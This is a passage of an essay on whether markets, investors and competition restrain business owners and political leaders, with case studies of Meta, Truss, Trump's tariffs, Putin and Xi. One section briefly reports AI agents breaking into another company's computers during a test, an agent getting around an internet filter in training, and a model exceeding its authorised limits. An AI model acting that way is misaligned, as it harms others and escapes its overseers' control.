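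Derek Parfit's best-known example on this subject is a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose a very painful operation on Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows how much it will hurt and that "Tuesday" is just a name. Some people think a sufficiently intelligent man would see that the day can't matter. Others agree that his preference is irrational but deny that intelligence would cure it, because he has made no factual mistake and his preferences are consistent. Even if reasoning makes our views more coherent, they may still be awful.

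The disagreement is about whether people can discover what is worth wanting in the way they discover mathematical truths. Aaronson accepts that a brilliant paperclip maker is possible. His doubt that one is likely still stands, because the replies do little to show how likely one is.

Markets are poor evidence for either side, because Aaronson was talking about a mind that understands moral arguments and might apply them to itself. A market doesn't consider whether telescopes are worth making. A pessimist could say that markets have become far more capable over the past two centuries, while rich and powerful people want much the same things as before. An optimist could point to Henrich's results and say that markets have made people kinder. We can't infer from either argument how moral arguments would affect a mind that understands them.

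People in a market think about their goals, and sometimes those goals change. But markets grew alongside schools, newspapers and elections, so it is hard to know how much of the change came from trade. Even if trade made people fairer, the cause was probably regular dealings with strangers rather than accurate prices, so a market whose prices were often badly wrong might have done just as much good.

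### Knowing better without being in charge

Even if traders knew what a ruler ought to want, they would still need a way to make him want it. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that superior intelligence often doesn't bring that kind of power. He writes that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals in many areas would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, then the people who have the most of it, such as physicists, aren't the most powerful. Patel thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust that let someone get many people to cooperate. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate.

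Patel, writing about AI, gives an example that also fits markets well. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire, but he had no say in what the empire was for. A market full of inventive people can likewise make a country's rulers much more capable without giving the inventors any influence over the rulers' goals.

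Some readers of Patel's essay objected that he had shown only that intelligence isn't enough to gain power. Charisma and a taste for risk matter too, they said, but a person with an IQ of 70 is unlikely to become president. A longer objection, on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that anything large takes people with different talents, so power goes to whoever can direct the others. An AI might have both a physicist's understanding and a politician's social sense, and run thousands of copies of itself with the same goals. These objections are serious for Patel's argument about AI, but they matter less for markets, because traders don't share a goal or a plan for changing anyone's mind.

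In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, Fukuyama writes that engineers know what a good city water system looks like, but many poor cities don't have one. Residents don't want higher bills, unionised water workers don't want to lose their jobs to automation, businesses don't want anyone digging up the street, and the finance minister has other priorities. Fukuyama thinks a superintelligent machine might understand all this and still be unable to overcome it.

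Money can remove some of these obstacles. A water company that expected large profits could pay the workers to retire early and compensate the businesses. But in many poor countries, armed gangs buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. The gangs are traders too, and a working water system would put them out of business.

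## Can competition and investors stop a business owner's costly project?

An owner who ignores every argument against a project still has to pay for it, and the money may run out if customers leave. If the share price falls, other investors may sell their shares, vote against the owner or try to buy the company. These checks depend on customers and investors having choices, and owners have found ways to remove most of those choices.

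### Running out of money

A firm that keeps losing money eventually closes. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that this can leave sensible firms in business even if nobody running them has any foresight. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the cars on that road are still moving, and their drivers appear to have chosen wisely.

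But a firm can survive without making the largest possible profit. Alchian wrote that it needs only a positive profit, which means doing better than its actual rivals rather than some perfect one. An owner whose main business earns $10 billion a year can therefore lose $3 billion a year on a hobby as long as nobody takes the main business away. A firm's long survival doesn't prove good judgement, because it can come from luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, each pair stopping when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

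When a firm fails, its staff and suppliers often suffer more than its owner, who usually loses only the money he invested. A rich owner can also keep funding a project that loses money. Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, for $44 billion in 2022, and said the following summer that its advertising revenue had fallen by about half. He didn't reverse the changes that had driven advertisers away. In 2025 his AI company, xAI, bought X in a deal that valued X at $33 billion.

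### Employers who discriminate

In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), the economist Gary Becker predicted that competition would penalize prejudiced employers. Suppose men earn $30 an hour and equally good women earn $25. An employer who dislikes hiring women might act as if each one cost him $32, so he hires men. With 100 workers, he pays $500 an hour more than a rival who hires women. If competition has already pushed prices down to the rival's costs, he makes a loss. As unprejudiced firms grow, they also bid up women's wages until the gap closes.

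Some evidence supports Becker. Sandra Black and Philip Strahan found that after American states let banks expand more freely, and so compete more, men's wages in banking fell by about 12% and women's by only 3%, while women's share of management jobs rose. The sociologist Devah Pager followed up employers from a 2004 experiment in which matched black and white applicants applied for the same jobs in New York. By 2010, 36% of the employers that had discriminated were out of business, compared with 17% of the others. Her sample was small, though, and badly run firms may be more likely both to discriminate and to fail.

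Large companies still discriminate against Black applicants. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest American employers, and reported in 2022 that a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. A fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the lost replies. An employer with comfortable profits can afford to act on his prejudice.

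Becker also recognised that customers can be prejudiced. If diners avoid restaurants with Black waiters, an owner who hires them loses money. Competition then puts the fair employer at a disadvantage, because owners lose money when they ignore what customers want, whether or not those wants are decent.

### Takeovers

A manager can also lose his job when profits fall. In *Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control* (1965), the legal scholar Henry Manne argued that a badly run company attracts buyers because its shares are cheap compared with what they could be worth. Suppose they trade at $60 but would be worth $100 if the chief executive dropped his favourite project. A raider could offer $80, buy enough shares to replace him, cancel the project and gain $20 a share. This works only if share prices reflect mistakes that managers don't see, and Yudkowsky thought they often do.

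A takeover removes the manager's power without changing his mind, and the threat of one may be enough to make him drop the project. But small shareholders may refuse to sell. If they expect the takeover to succeed, they would rather keep a share that will soon be worth $100 than sell it for $80, and if they all refuse, the takeover fails.

Managers can make takeovers harder with defenses such as a poison pill, which lets every shareholder except the raider buy new shares cheaply once the raider's stake passes a set size. In the 1980s, many American states also passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that companies under these laws paid their workers more, opened and closed fewer factories, and became less productive. The fear of a takeover had therefore probably put some pressure on managers, but when that fear eased, they seem to have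 been more inclined to avoid difficult decisions than to pursue grand projects.

An owner with more than half of the votes needs none of these defences, because he can just refuse to sell.

### Investors who sell

When one investor sells a share to another, the company neither gains nor loses money. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, explain that the sale can still affect the company in two ways. The new shareholder might press harder for change than the old one did, which is unlikely if the old one sold for reasons of conscience. The sale might also lower the share price, which would make it more expensive for the company to raise money for new projects.

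The second effect is tiny. Ethical investors control less than 2% of US stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that this raises those companies' cost of capital, the yearly return that investors require, by 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points). A company raising $10 billion would therefore pay about $440,000 more a year.

A textbook model of risk helps to explain this. If some investors refuse to hold "dirty" shares, the rest have to hold more of them, and they want an extra yearly return of roughly

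P × D × x/(1 − x) × (1 − ρ²)

Here P is the reward that investors get for the risk of holding shares in general, D is the dirty companies' share of the market, x is the fraction of wealth that avoids them, and ρ is the correlation between dirty and clean shares. The formula assumes that dirty shares are about as risky as the market. Because the two groups of shares tend to rise and fall together, ρ is close to 1, and investors need little persuading to swap one for the other. With P at 6%, D at a quarter and ρ at 0.925, which I chose to match the published estimate, the formula gives:

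| Share of wealth that avoids dirty companies | Rise in their cost of capital |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0044 percentage points |
| 50% | 0.22 percentage points |
| 80% | 0.87 percentage points |

Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that ethical investors would need over 80% of the market to have a significant effect. They also find that share prices barely moved when companies joined or left a leading ethical index.

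Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) cites a study in which companies with markedly worse environmental and social scores had expected returns 13 basis points a month higher, or about 1.6 percentage points a year. That difference is large enough to stop some projects, but investors may want the extra return because such companies face more lawsuits and regulation, rather than because ethical investors have sold their shares.

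These estimates concern companies that are harmful but profitable. If a project loses money, selfish investors want to sell too, and nobody will pay the old price, so the shares can fall a long way. Even then, an owner whose main business produces plenty of cash may not need to sell new shares to fund the project.

### Investors who vote

Shareholders who keep their shares can vote. In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) compare voting with selling shares in a model where each company can pay to stop polluting. Some people in the model care a little about strangers, and value a stranger's dollar λ times as much as their own, where λ is between 0 and 1.

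Suppose a company could prevent $50 million of harm from its pollution by spending $20 million, and a woman owns a millionth of its shares. Cleaning up would cost her $20 and make the world $30 million better off. Even if she values a stranger's dollar at a hundredth of a cent, the net benefit is worth $3,000 to her, so she votes to clean up. If most shareholders are like her, the company stops polluting.

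Selling shares requires much more of an ethical investor than voting does. Selfish investors buy many of the shares that ethical investors sell, so the share price falls less. In the model, nobody sells unless the most ethical investors would be willing to pay for most of the clean-up themselves. Selling can also push a company into a clean-up that costs more than the harm it prevents. But selling works better than voting if most shareholders are purely selfish, because voting then achieves nothing.

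An investor with a very small stake can win a shareholder vote. In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, persuaded other shareholders to elect three of its candidates to the board. The new directors didn't change the company's goal, though, and Exxon went on to expand its oil production.

Broccardo and colleagues assume that the vote is binding, but most shareholder proposals in the United States are only advisory. They also assume that no single person can decide the result. If one man owned 13% of the polluting company and had most of the votes, cleaning up would cost him $2.6 million. He would vote for it only if he cared about strangers nearly 900 times as much as the small shareholder does.

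### What control is worth

In a company with dual-class shares, some shares, usually the founder's, have more votes than others, so one person can have most of the votes with 13% of the shares. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, each of Mark Zuckerberg's Class B shares has ten votes, compared with one for each ordinary Class A share.

Whoever controls a company can get benefits that other shareholders don't, which economists call private benefits of control. An owner might have the company buy supplies from his brother at an above-market price, or he might enjoy being in charge. These benefits are hard to measure directly, because shareholders could usually stop an owner if they could prove in court what he was taking.

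In *Private Benefits of Control*, Dyck and Zingales (2002) looked at what people pay for control. When a large block of shares changes hands privately, the buyer often pays more per share than the market price just after the announcement. Since every share pays the same dividend, the difference should reflect the value of control. In 1999, for example, the Ofer brothers bought 53% of Israel Corporation for 508 shekels a share, when the market price was 363. They paid 40% extra on 53% of the shares, so control was worth about 21% of the company's total market value.

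Across 412 such sales in 39 countries, control was worth 14% of a company's value on average. The figure ranged from −4% in Japan, where many of the companies were in financial trouble, to 65% in Brazil. In the United States it was 1.8%, or 3.5% when adjusted for how much the new owner was likely to improve the company. Private benefits were smaller where companies faced more competition, but newspaper circulation and tax compliance predicted them best. Tax compliance may matter because tax inspectors, like small shareholders, want to know where the profits went. *International private benefits of control* (Nguyen and Liu, 2011) found that private benefits had fallen significantly by 1999–2007.

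The low American figure suggests that theft by controlling owners is limited, but it tells us less about their costly projects, because a founder who values control more than any buyer would is unlikely to sell it and so is unlikely to be among the 412 sales.

### Zuckerberg and virtual reality

Zuckerberg renamed Facebook as Meta in October 2021 to show his commitment to the "metaverse", a set of virtual worlds where he expected people to work and play. The company's accounts show how much its virtual reality and smart glasses division, Reality Labs, has lost:

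| Year | Reality Labs operating loss | Change in Meta's share price |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $10.2 billion | +23% |
| 2022 | $13.7 billion | −64% |
| 2023 | $16.1 billion | +194% |
| 2024 | $17.7 billion | +65% |
| 2025 | $19.2 billion | +13% |

Meta's shares fell in 2022 partly because of virtual reality, but also because interest rates were rising, TikTok was taking users, and Meta expected Apple's new privacy rules to cost it about $10 billion in revenue. Investors complained about the metaverse. In October, the investment firm Altimeter published a letter asking Meta to cut its staff by a fifth and limit metaverse spending to $5 billion a year. Two days later, Meta said that Reality Labs would lose significantly more in 2023, and its shares fell by about a quarter the next day.

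Zuckerberg then cut costs, laying off 11,000 people in November and announcing another 10,000 job cuts in March. Meta spent $88 billion in 2023, down from the $96 billion or more it had expected, and its shares nearly tripled that year. Yet Reality Labs' losses grew to over three times the spending limit Altimeter had proposed.

So investors probably corrected one of Zuckerberg's beliefs, but not the one they had complained about most. He told his staff that he had expected the pandemic's surge in online activity to last, and admitted, "I got this wrong." He might have learned that from slower revenue growth alone, even if the share price had not fallen. Investors made virtual reality more expensive for him but did not make him stop. He owned about 13% of the company, so his share of the 2025 loss was roughly $2.6 billion, and other shareholders bore the remaining $16.6 billion.

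The losses may now be shrinking. Meta (2026) expects Reality Labs to lose $18 billion to $19 billion this year and around $15 billion in 2027, as it moves money to other priorities, mainly AI. Meta seems to be doing this more because it has changed its mind about which technology matters most than because investors objected, since it also plans $135 billion to $145 billion of capital spending this year. Morningstar's *Meta Earnings* says investors are again doubting how Meta allocates its money, this time over AI rather than Reality Labs. Meta can afford to keep spending despite their doubts, since it made an operating profit of $13 billion in the third quarter of 2026, even after Reality Labs' losses and a $9.9 billion legal charge.

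Zuckerberg hasn't lost any power either. In October 2026, Meta announced a new class of non-voting shares, which it can sell to raise money without diluting his control. According to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* (2026), he has 60.6% of the votes and owns 13.4% of the company. A committee of independent directors proposed ending his extra votes if he died, left the company or sold much of his stake, but he said he wouldn't support that. Geo.tv's *Mark Zuckerberg's California wealth tax deal, explained* (2026) reports that ordinary shareholders didn't vote on the new shares, because he can approve them alone.

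The committee had a reason to want him in charge, because Meta's shares had risen by more than 1,700% since the company went public, compared with about 495% for the S&P 500 index of large American companies. People who bought the shares could also have known they were getting very little say. But his votes let him pursue bad ideas as well as good ones, and other shareholders can't choose between them.

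### When competition stops good projects

The blogger Scott Alexander sees the opposite problem in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He worries that competition overrides everyone's goals, including those of people who seem powerful. One of his examples is a factory owner who would like to pay his garment workers more. If he did, his clothes would cost more than his rivals' and he would go bankrupt, so his kindness doesn't improve the workers' lives. Alexander calls the force behind such situations Moloch, after the god in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", though nobody controls it and perhaps nobody wants its results.

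Alchian's argument explains why both this owner and Zuckerberg can exist. The factory owner has no profit to spare, so he can't afford any project that raises his costs, whether generous or foolish, while Zuckerberg has enormous profits and can afford both kinds. Alexander lists spare resources as one reason competition hasn't destroyed everything people value. Another is coordination, such as a law that makes every factory pay more.

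AI companies are a test case because they compete hard, but some also have a great deal of money. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new safety policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

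This is close to what Alexander would predict. A pause hurts a company most when its rivals are close behind or ahead, and the new policy gives up the pledge in just those cases. If rivals are no more careful, a lone pause may also do little for anyone's safety. But Anthropic wasn't facing bankruptcy like the garment maker. The prospect of falling behind was apparently enough to make it give up the pledge. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's sales had reached a yearly rate of more than $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*).

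OpenAI's decisions later in the year fit Alexander's view less well. In July, its AI agents, which can act on their own, broke into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In September, an agent got around an internet filter during training, and OpenAI paused training more widely, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

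Competition didn't prevent these pauses, and investors don't seem to have punished OpenAI much for them. The day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the company was seeking to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. But OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause, because another break-in could bring lawsuits, new laws and lost customers. The pauses are also recent, and rivals kept releasing models, including Anthropic, which launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

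A harder test would be a long pause that protected only outsiders while a rival took OpenAI's customers. Some leaders of AI companies seem to doubt that one company could manage such a pause alone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the pace needed managing.

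Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). Shareholders could not have outvoted him on that delay, just as they could not on the metaverse.

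## Can financial markets restrain a political leader?

Most governments borrow, and lenders can demand more interest or stop lending. But shareholders can't outvote a president, and nobody can buy a badly run country cheaply and replace its leader. Long before the modern bond market existed, some writers hoped that money would restrain rulers.

### The prince and the watch

In *The Passions and the Interests* (1977), the economist Albert Hirschman recovered a largely forgotten argument for commerce. Several writers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries were less interested in whether trade would enrich a country than in whether it would restrain its ruler. Princes had ruinous passions, such as the love of glory and conquest. The desire for money seemed duller and more predictable, so it might keep those passions in check.

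In 1748, Montesquieu gave the example of the bill of exchange, a written order to pay. A king could seize a merchant's field or warehouse, but the merchant could send his bills to Amsterdam before the king's men arrived. Montesquieu thought this had forced rulers to govern more wisely than they intended. The Scottish economist James Steuart compared the power of earlier princes to a wedge, which can split wood or stone, and the power of a prince with a modern economy to a watch, which breaks if anyone handles it roughly. The prince could still wreck the economy, but he would lose the revenue that made him powerful. Both writers expected princes to have the same passions as before, but to lose money by acting on them.

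Hirschman (1982) later noted that people had held these hopes confidently, though with a good deal of imagination, and he had doubts himself. If the economy is as delicate as a watch, a government can use its fragility as an excuse to silence strikers and protesters. Alexis de Tocqueville had feared that people absorbed in their business would give up their freedom to anyone who promised to protect that business. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly thinks the greatest merchants have become princes themselves, with all the old passions (*The Third Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

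The best-known later version of the argument is Norman Angell's *The Great Illusion* (1910). Angell, an English journalist, argued that conquest was no longer profitable, because modern wealth consisted largely of credit and contracts, which would be destroyed if an invader seized them. For example, if German soldiers emptied the vaults of the Bank of England, the panic would ruin German banks that did business in London.

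Angell argued that a great war would be futile, though he is often remembered as saying it was impossible. He thought governments might fight anyway for as long as they believed war would benefit them. The First World War impoverished even the winners, so it didn't refute his economics, but it is strong evidence against relying on that sort of economics to keep the peace. David Lloyd George, Britain's finance minister in 1914, recalled the governor of the Bank of England begging him to keep the country out of the war. The London Stock Exchange closed on 31 July. Governments then borrowed from their own citizens, printed money, and fought for four years. The historian Niall Ferguson found that bond prices had barely reflected the danger of a great war until late July 1914.

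### From a bond price to a decision

A government bond is a tradable promise of fixed payments. If investors think a policy will cause inflation or default, they pay less for the bond. The lower price raises the bond's yield, which is the return a new buyer would earn. The government then has to offer roughly that yield to borrow more.

This cost builds up slowly. Suppose a government's debt equals a year's national income, and it replaces a tenth of that debt each year. If yields rise by one percentage point, the extra interest is 0.1% of national income in the first year and takes ten years to reach the full 1%. A leader who expects to leave office in five years might not care about the full increase.

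Bondholders lose money much faster. A 30-year bond that pays 4% a year loses about 15% of its value as soon as yields rise from 4% to 5%. Funds that bought such bonds with borrowed money may fail. Banks charge more for mortgages, and if investors sell the currency as well, imports become more expensive. So the strongest pressure on a leader usually comes from voters, party colleagues and central bankers who see this damage. Prices can alarm these people, who still have to persuade the leader or remove him.

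### Britain, September 2022

Liz Truss became prime minister on 6 September 2022. On 23 September her finance minister, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without the usual forecast from the independent budget watchdog. He promised more over the weekend, and when markets opened the pound fell to a record low of $1.035, according to ConservativeHome's *The Truss government revisited* (2023). In the three trading days to 28 September, the yield on 30-year British government bonds rose by 1.3 percentage points. Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Financial stability buy/sell tools*, say this was three times larger than any other move over a similar period.

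The Bank of England then bought gilts. On 3 October the government dropped its plan to abolish the top rate of income tax. On 14 October Truss sacked Kwarteng after 37 days and gave up her cut to corporation tax, as Smith and Gard (2022) reported in *Truss Sacks Kwarteng, Confirms Tax U-Turn*. Kwarteng's successor, Jeremy Hunt, reversed most of the rest three days later. Truss announced her resignation on 20 October.

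Much of the fall in gilt prices came from the way British pension schemes had borrowed, rather than from investors' opinions of the budget, so this was only partly a case of a market correcting a leader in four weeks. Many schemes had invested in liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow money to buy gilts. *What caused the LDI crisis?* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) gives the example of a pension scheme with £100. It puts £30 into an LDI fund, which borrows £120 and buys £150 of gilts. If gilt prices drop by 20%, the fund's gilts are worth £120, exactly what it owes, and the £30 is gone. The scheme still has £70 elsewhere and could rescue the fund, but its trustees may take too long to approve this. The fund has to sell gilts immediately, which pushes their price down further and forces other funds to sell.

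To measure this effect, Pinter and colleagues compared gilts of similar length that LDI funds held in different amounts. At the worst point, the gilts these funds held most heavily were about 7% cheaper than the others. They estimate that forced selling caused half of the fall in gilt prices and the government's plans probably caused the rest. Forced selling might have caused more than half if the Bank hadn't bought gilts. Their working paper, *Fire sales of safe assets* (2024), estimates a discount nearer 10% but the same split between the two causes.

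Truss's defenders also blame the Bank. On the day before Kwarteng's announcement, it had raised interest rates to 2.25% and confirmed that it would start selling some of the gilts it owned. This may have left the market weaker, but the Bank had signalled those sales in August, so they can't have surprised many investors. At least some of the discipline on the government did come from the Bank, a public institution, because it set a deadline for its support. It bought £19.3 billion of gilts in all, but announced at the start that it would stop on 14 October. If lenders were still worried then, prices could collapse again. Truss sacked Kwarteng that day.

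Truss was also unusually weak. Only 113 of the 357 Conservative members of parliament (MPs) had backed her in their final ballot, and by the end of September one poll put the opposition 33 points ahead. On 19 October her home secretary resigned and a vote on fracking became chaotic. A prime minister with a loyal party might have dropped the tax cuts and kept her job.

It is harder to say whether investors were right about the policy. Europe Economics' *Did Liz Truss Crash the Economy* (2025), a consultancy report, argues that the turmoil did no lasting damage. Unemployment stayed around historic lows, gilt yields fell back, the pound recovered, and the Bank made a profit on the gilts it had bought. This is a fair answer to the claim that Truss crashed the economy, but it doesn't show that her tax cuts were harmless, because the government abandoned most of them before they could take effect.

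### American tariffs, April 2025

On 2 April 2025 Donald Trump announced a 10% tariff on most imports, with much higher rates for dozens of countries. By the close on 8 April, the S&P 500 share index had fallen by 12%. When shares crash, investors usually buy American government bonds for safety, and at first they did. But the yield on ten-year bonds then rose from about 4% on 4 April to about 4.5% on 9 April, and the dollar fell.

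The higher tariffs took effect on 9 April, and that afternoon Trump paused most of them for 90 days. He kept the 10% rate and raised the tariff on Chinese goods. The S&P 500 rose by 9.5% that day, one of its largest daily gains ever. Trump said that he had been watching the bond market and that people were getting "a little queasy".

His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the pause had been the strategy all along, to get other countries to negotiate. Business leaders and Republican senators had also been lobbying for a retreat. As in Britain, some of the selling probably came from funds unwinding trades they had made with borrowed money. Still, Trump's own remark and the timing make it likely that the bond market affected at least when he paused.

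The policy continued after the pause. Shares were back at a record high by the end of June, and in August Trump imposed new tariffs of 10% to 41% on most trading partners. The Budget Lab at Yale estimated that the average American tariff was then above 17%, compared with about 2.4% at the start of the year. Trump has praised tariffs since the 1980s, and nothing suggests that the crash changed his mind. He may have learned from it to introduce tariffs more gradually, after negotiating with each country.

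Courts acted much more slowly than markets, but they could remove one of Trump's legal powers, while investors could only make the tariffs look expensive for as long as prices were falling. In May 2025 the Court of International Trade ruled that the emergency law he had relied on didn't authorise these tariffs. The government kept collecting them during its appeals, until the Supreme Court ruled against it six to three in February 2026. Trump responded by announcing a new global tariff under a different law, which allows one for only 150 days unless Congress extends it.

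Traders can weaken this pressure if they expect the leader to retreat. In May 2025 the *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong named the "TACO" trade, short for "Trump always chickens out", because investors had learned to buy after each threat. Suppose shares are worth 100 without a tariff and 80 with one, and the president retreats only if the index drops below 90. If traders are 90% sure that he will retreat, they value shares at 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 80 = 98. The president sees a drop of only 2 and goes ahead with the tariff. The economists Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Simpson Prescott studied this problem in 2010. When people use a price to decide whether to step in, the price also reflects the chance that they will, which makes it a worse guide to whether they should.

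### Russia's war in Ukraine

Russian shares fell by a third on 24 February 2022, the day Vladimir Putin launched his full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Western governments then froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, roughly half the total. The rouble fell from about 80 per dollar to around 120 in early March.

The Russian state responded by suspending much of the market. It closed the Moscow stock exchange for nearly a month, restricted how much money people could take abroad, and made exporters sell 80% of their foreign earnings for roubles. The central bank raised its interest rate from 9.5% to 20%. By the end of June the rouble was at about 52 to the dollar, its strongest level in seven years. That exchange rate was weak evidence of what people thought of the government, because they couldn't freely sell roubles and Russia was importing much less.

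Putin hardly needed foreign lenders. Russia's government debt was less than a fifth of national income, and it could sell new bonds to its own banks. High oil and gas prices gave the country a record trade surplus in 2022. Some of that money came from European countries that had frozen Russia's reserves, so part of the explanation may be that the sanctions left out Russia's most valuable exports. A stricter embargo would have hurt more, but governments would have made that decision rather than traders.

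The people who lost the most money couldn't do much about the war either. The banker Oleg Tinkov, who criticised it in April 2022, said he had to sell his stake in the bank he founded for about 3% of its true value. Putin had published a long essay in 2021 arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. If he meant it, falling share prices couldn't have made his goal much less attractive to him. Russia was still fighting four years later, even though the central bank's interest rate had at one point reached 21%. Finance made the war more expensive and may have limited what Russia could buy for it.

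### China and its technology firms

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, gave a speech criticising China's financial regulators. On 3 November they halted the stock market listing of his payments company, Ant Group, two days before what would have been the largest share sale in history. The government fined Alibaba $2.8 billion the following April. In July 2021 it banned companies from tutoring children in school subjects for profit, which wiped out most of the tutoring industry.

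Investors clearly disapproved. Alibaba's shares lost about four-fifths of their value in the two years after Ma's speech, though strict Covid lockdowns and a slowing economy also contributed. In October 2022 Xi Jinping secured a third term as Communist Party leader and filled the top posts with his allies. On the next trading day an index of Chinese companies listed in America fell by 14%, but Xi stayed in office and kept his allies. China's government could borrow from savers at home, who had few legal ways to move their money abroad.

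Xi has shown some signs of retreat. In March 2022, after another steep fall, a senior official promised policies that would be good for markets, and Hong Kong shares rose by 9% that day. In February 2025 Xi held a friendly public meeting with technology bosses, including Ma. Share prices may have persuaded him that the crackdown was doing more harm than he had expected. But youth unemployment had also risen sharply, and he needed these companies because America had limited chip exports. Or he may have got what he wanted, as Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023 and no other founder has since made a speech like Ma's.

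Ma was also powerful, with a fortune of tens of billions of dollars. Losing control of a company is one of the four kinds of correction, but the state, not a market, took away his control of Ant.

### Why Truss fell and Putin didn't

| Leader | Need for outside lenders | Who could remove the leader | Likely correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truss | High | Her own MPs, within days | Tax cuts became too costly, and she lost office |
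| Trump | High, though many investors want dollars | Congress, in theory | Tariffs delayed and reduced, perhaps a belief about tactics |
| Putin | Low | Almost nobody | War became more expensive |
| Xi | Low | A few senior officials | Perhaps a belief about how far to go |

None of the four seems to have changed their final goal. Truss admitted that she hadn't understood how vulnerable the pension funds were, but in 2023 she was still defending her tax cuts and complaining that she never had a realistic chance to carry them out.

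A leader's need for outside money matters most at the start of a crisis. Britain imports more than it exports and relies on foreigners to cover the difference, so it couldn't wait for lenders to calm down. Russia could, and closing the exchange gave it more time. Sudden losses also put more pressure on a leader than gradual ones. A loss spread over ten years leaves time to find other lenders or blame someone else, whereas British ministers had days. But forced selling distorts prices most when they fall fastest, so leaders may feel the most pressure when prices are least informative.

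Financial losses weaken a leader politically when rivals can use them to force the leader out. If Conservative MPs hadn't been able to replace Truss, lenders could only have made her mini-budget more expensive to fund. Trump faced no serious threat of removal in April 2025, yet he retreated on tariffs within a week, perhaps because he treats share prices as a measure of his own success. So a leader who can't easily be removed may still respond to markets if he happens to care about them.

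The leader's goals may matter most. Truss promised tax cuts mainly to make the economy grow, and a financial crisis works against growth. Putin seems to have been willing to sacrifice a lot of growth to control Ukraine. Markets are therefore likely to be weakest against conquerors, whom Montesquieu and Steuart most wanted to restrain.

Four dramatic cases can't show how often markets restrain leaders. They also leave out policies that leaders quietly dropped for fear of how markets would react. Bill Clinton, for example, won the 1992 election promising a middle-class tax cut but gave it up before his first budget, partly because his advisers told him a smaller deficit would lower bond yields. No crash occurred, so the episode is easy to miss, but it may be more typical than Truss's.

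### A mistake nobody could profit from fixing

Traders can also know that a policy is wrong and have no way to change it. Yudkowsky (2017) gives the example of the Bank of Japan in *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the first chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*. He thought the bank had cost Japan trillions of dollars by creating too little money.

Suppose Japanese shares would be worth 100 under a good monetary policy and 80 under the actual one. If all investors know the policy is bad, the price is already 80, and betting against Japan earns nothing. An investor could make 25% by buying shares and then persuading the Bank of Japan to improve its policy. But only the Bank's governors controlled the money supply. They received no bonus when the economy grew, and no corporate raider could buy the Bank and replace them.

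The bond market was of little help either. If a central bank lets prices fall, the fixed payments on government bonds buy more. Lenders to Japan's government therefore had little reason to complain, and it could borrow for ten years at less than 1%. A leader can learn from high yields that money is too loose, but can mistake low yields for approval when money is too tight.

Voters eventually changed Japan's monetary policy, which investors had been unable to do. Shinzo Abe campaigned on the issue and became prime minister in December 2012. He chose a new governor of the Bank of Japan, Haruhiko Kuroda, who began creating money on a huge scale the following spring. According to Yudkowsky, the economy, which had been shrinking, immediately grew by 2.3%.

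Later assessments are less favorable. Matthew Barnett points out in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* that Japan's economy had not been shrinking before 2013, apart from the fall caused by the global financial crisis. It grew by about 2% that year, but Barnett couldn't see any clear change in the trend afterwards, although a gain of trillions of dollars ought to be easier to see. Inflation also stayed below the Bank's 2% target for most of the following decade. Barnett doesn't think creating more money was a mistake, and it may well have helped. Unemployment fell to a very low level, and Japan's working-age population was shrinking, so growth might otherwise have slowed.

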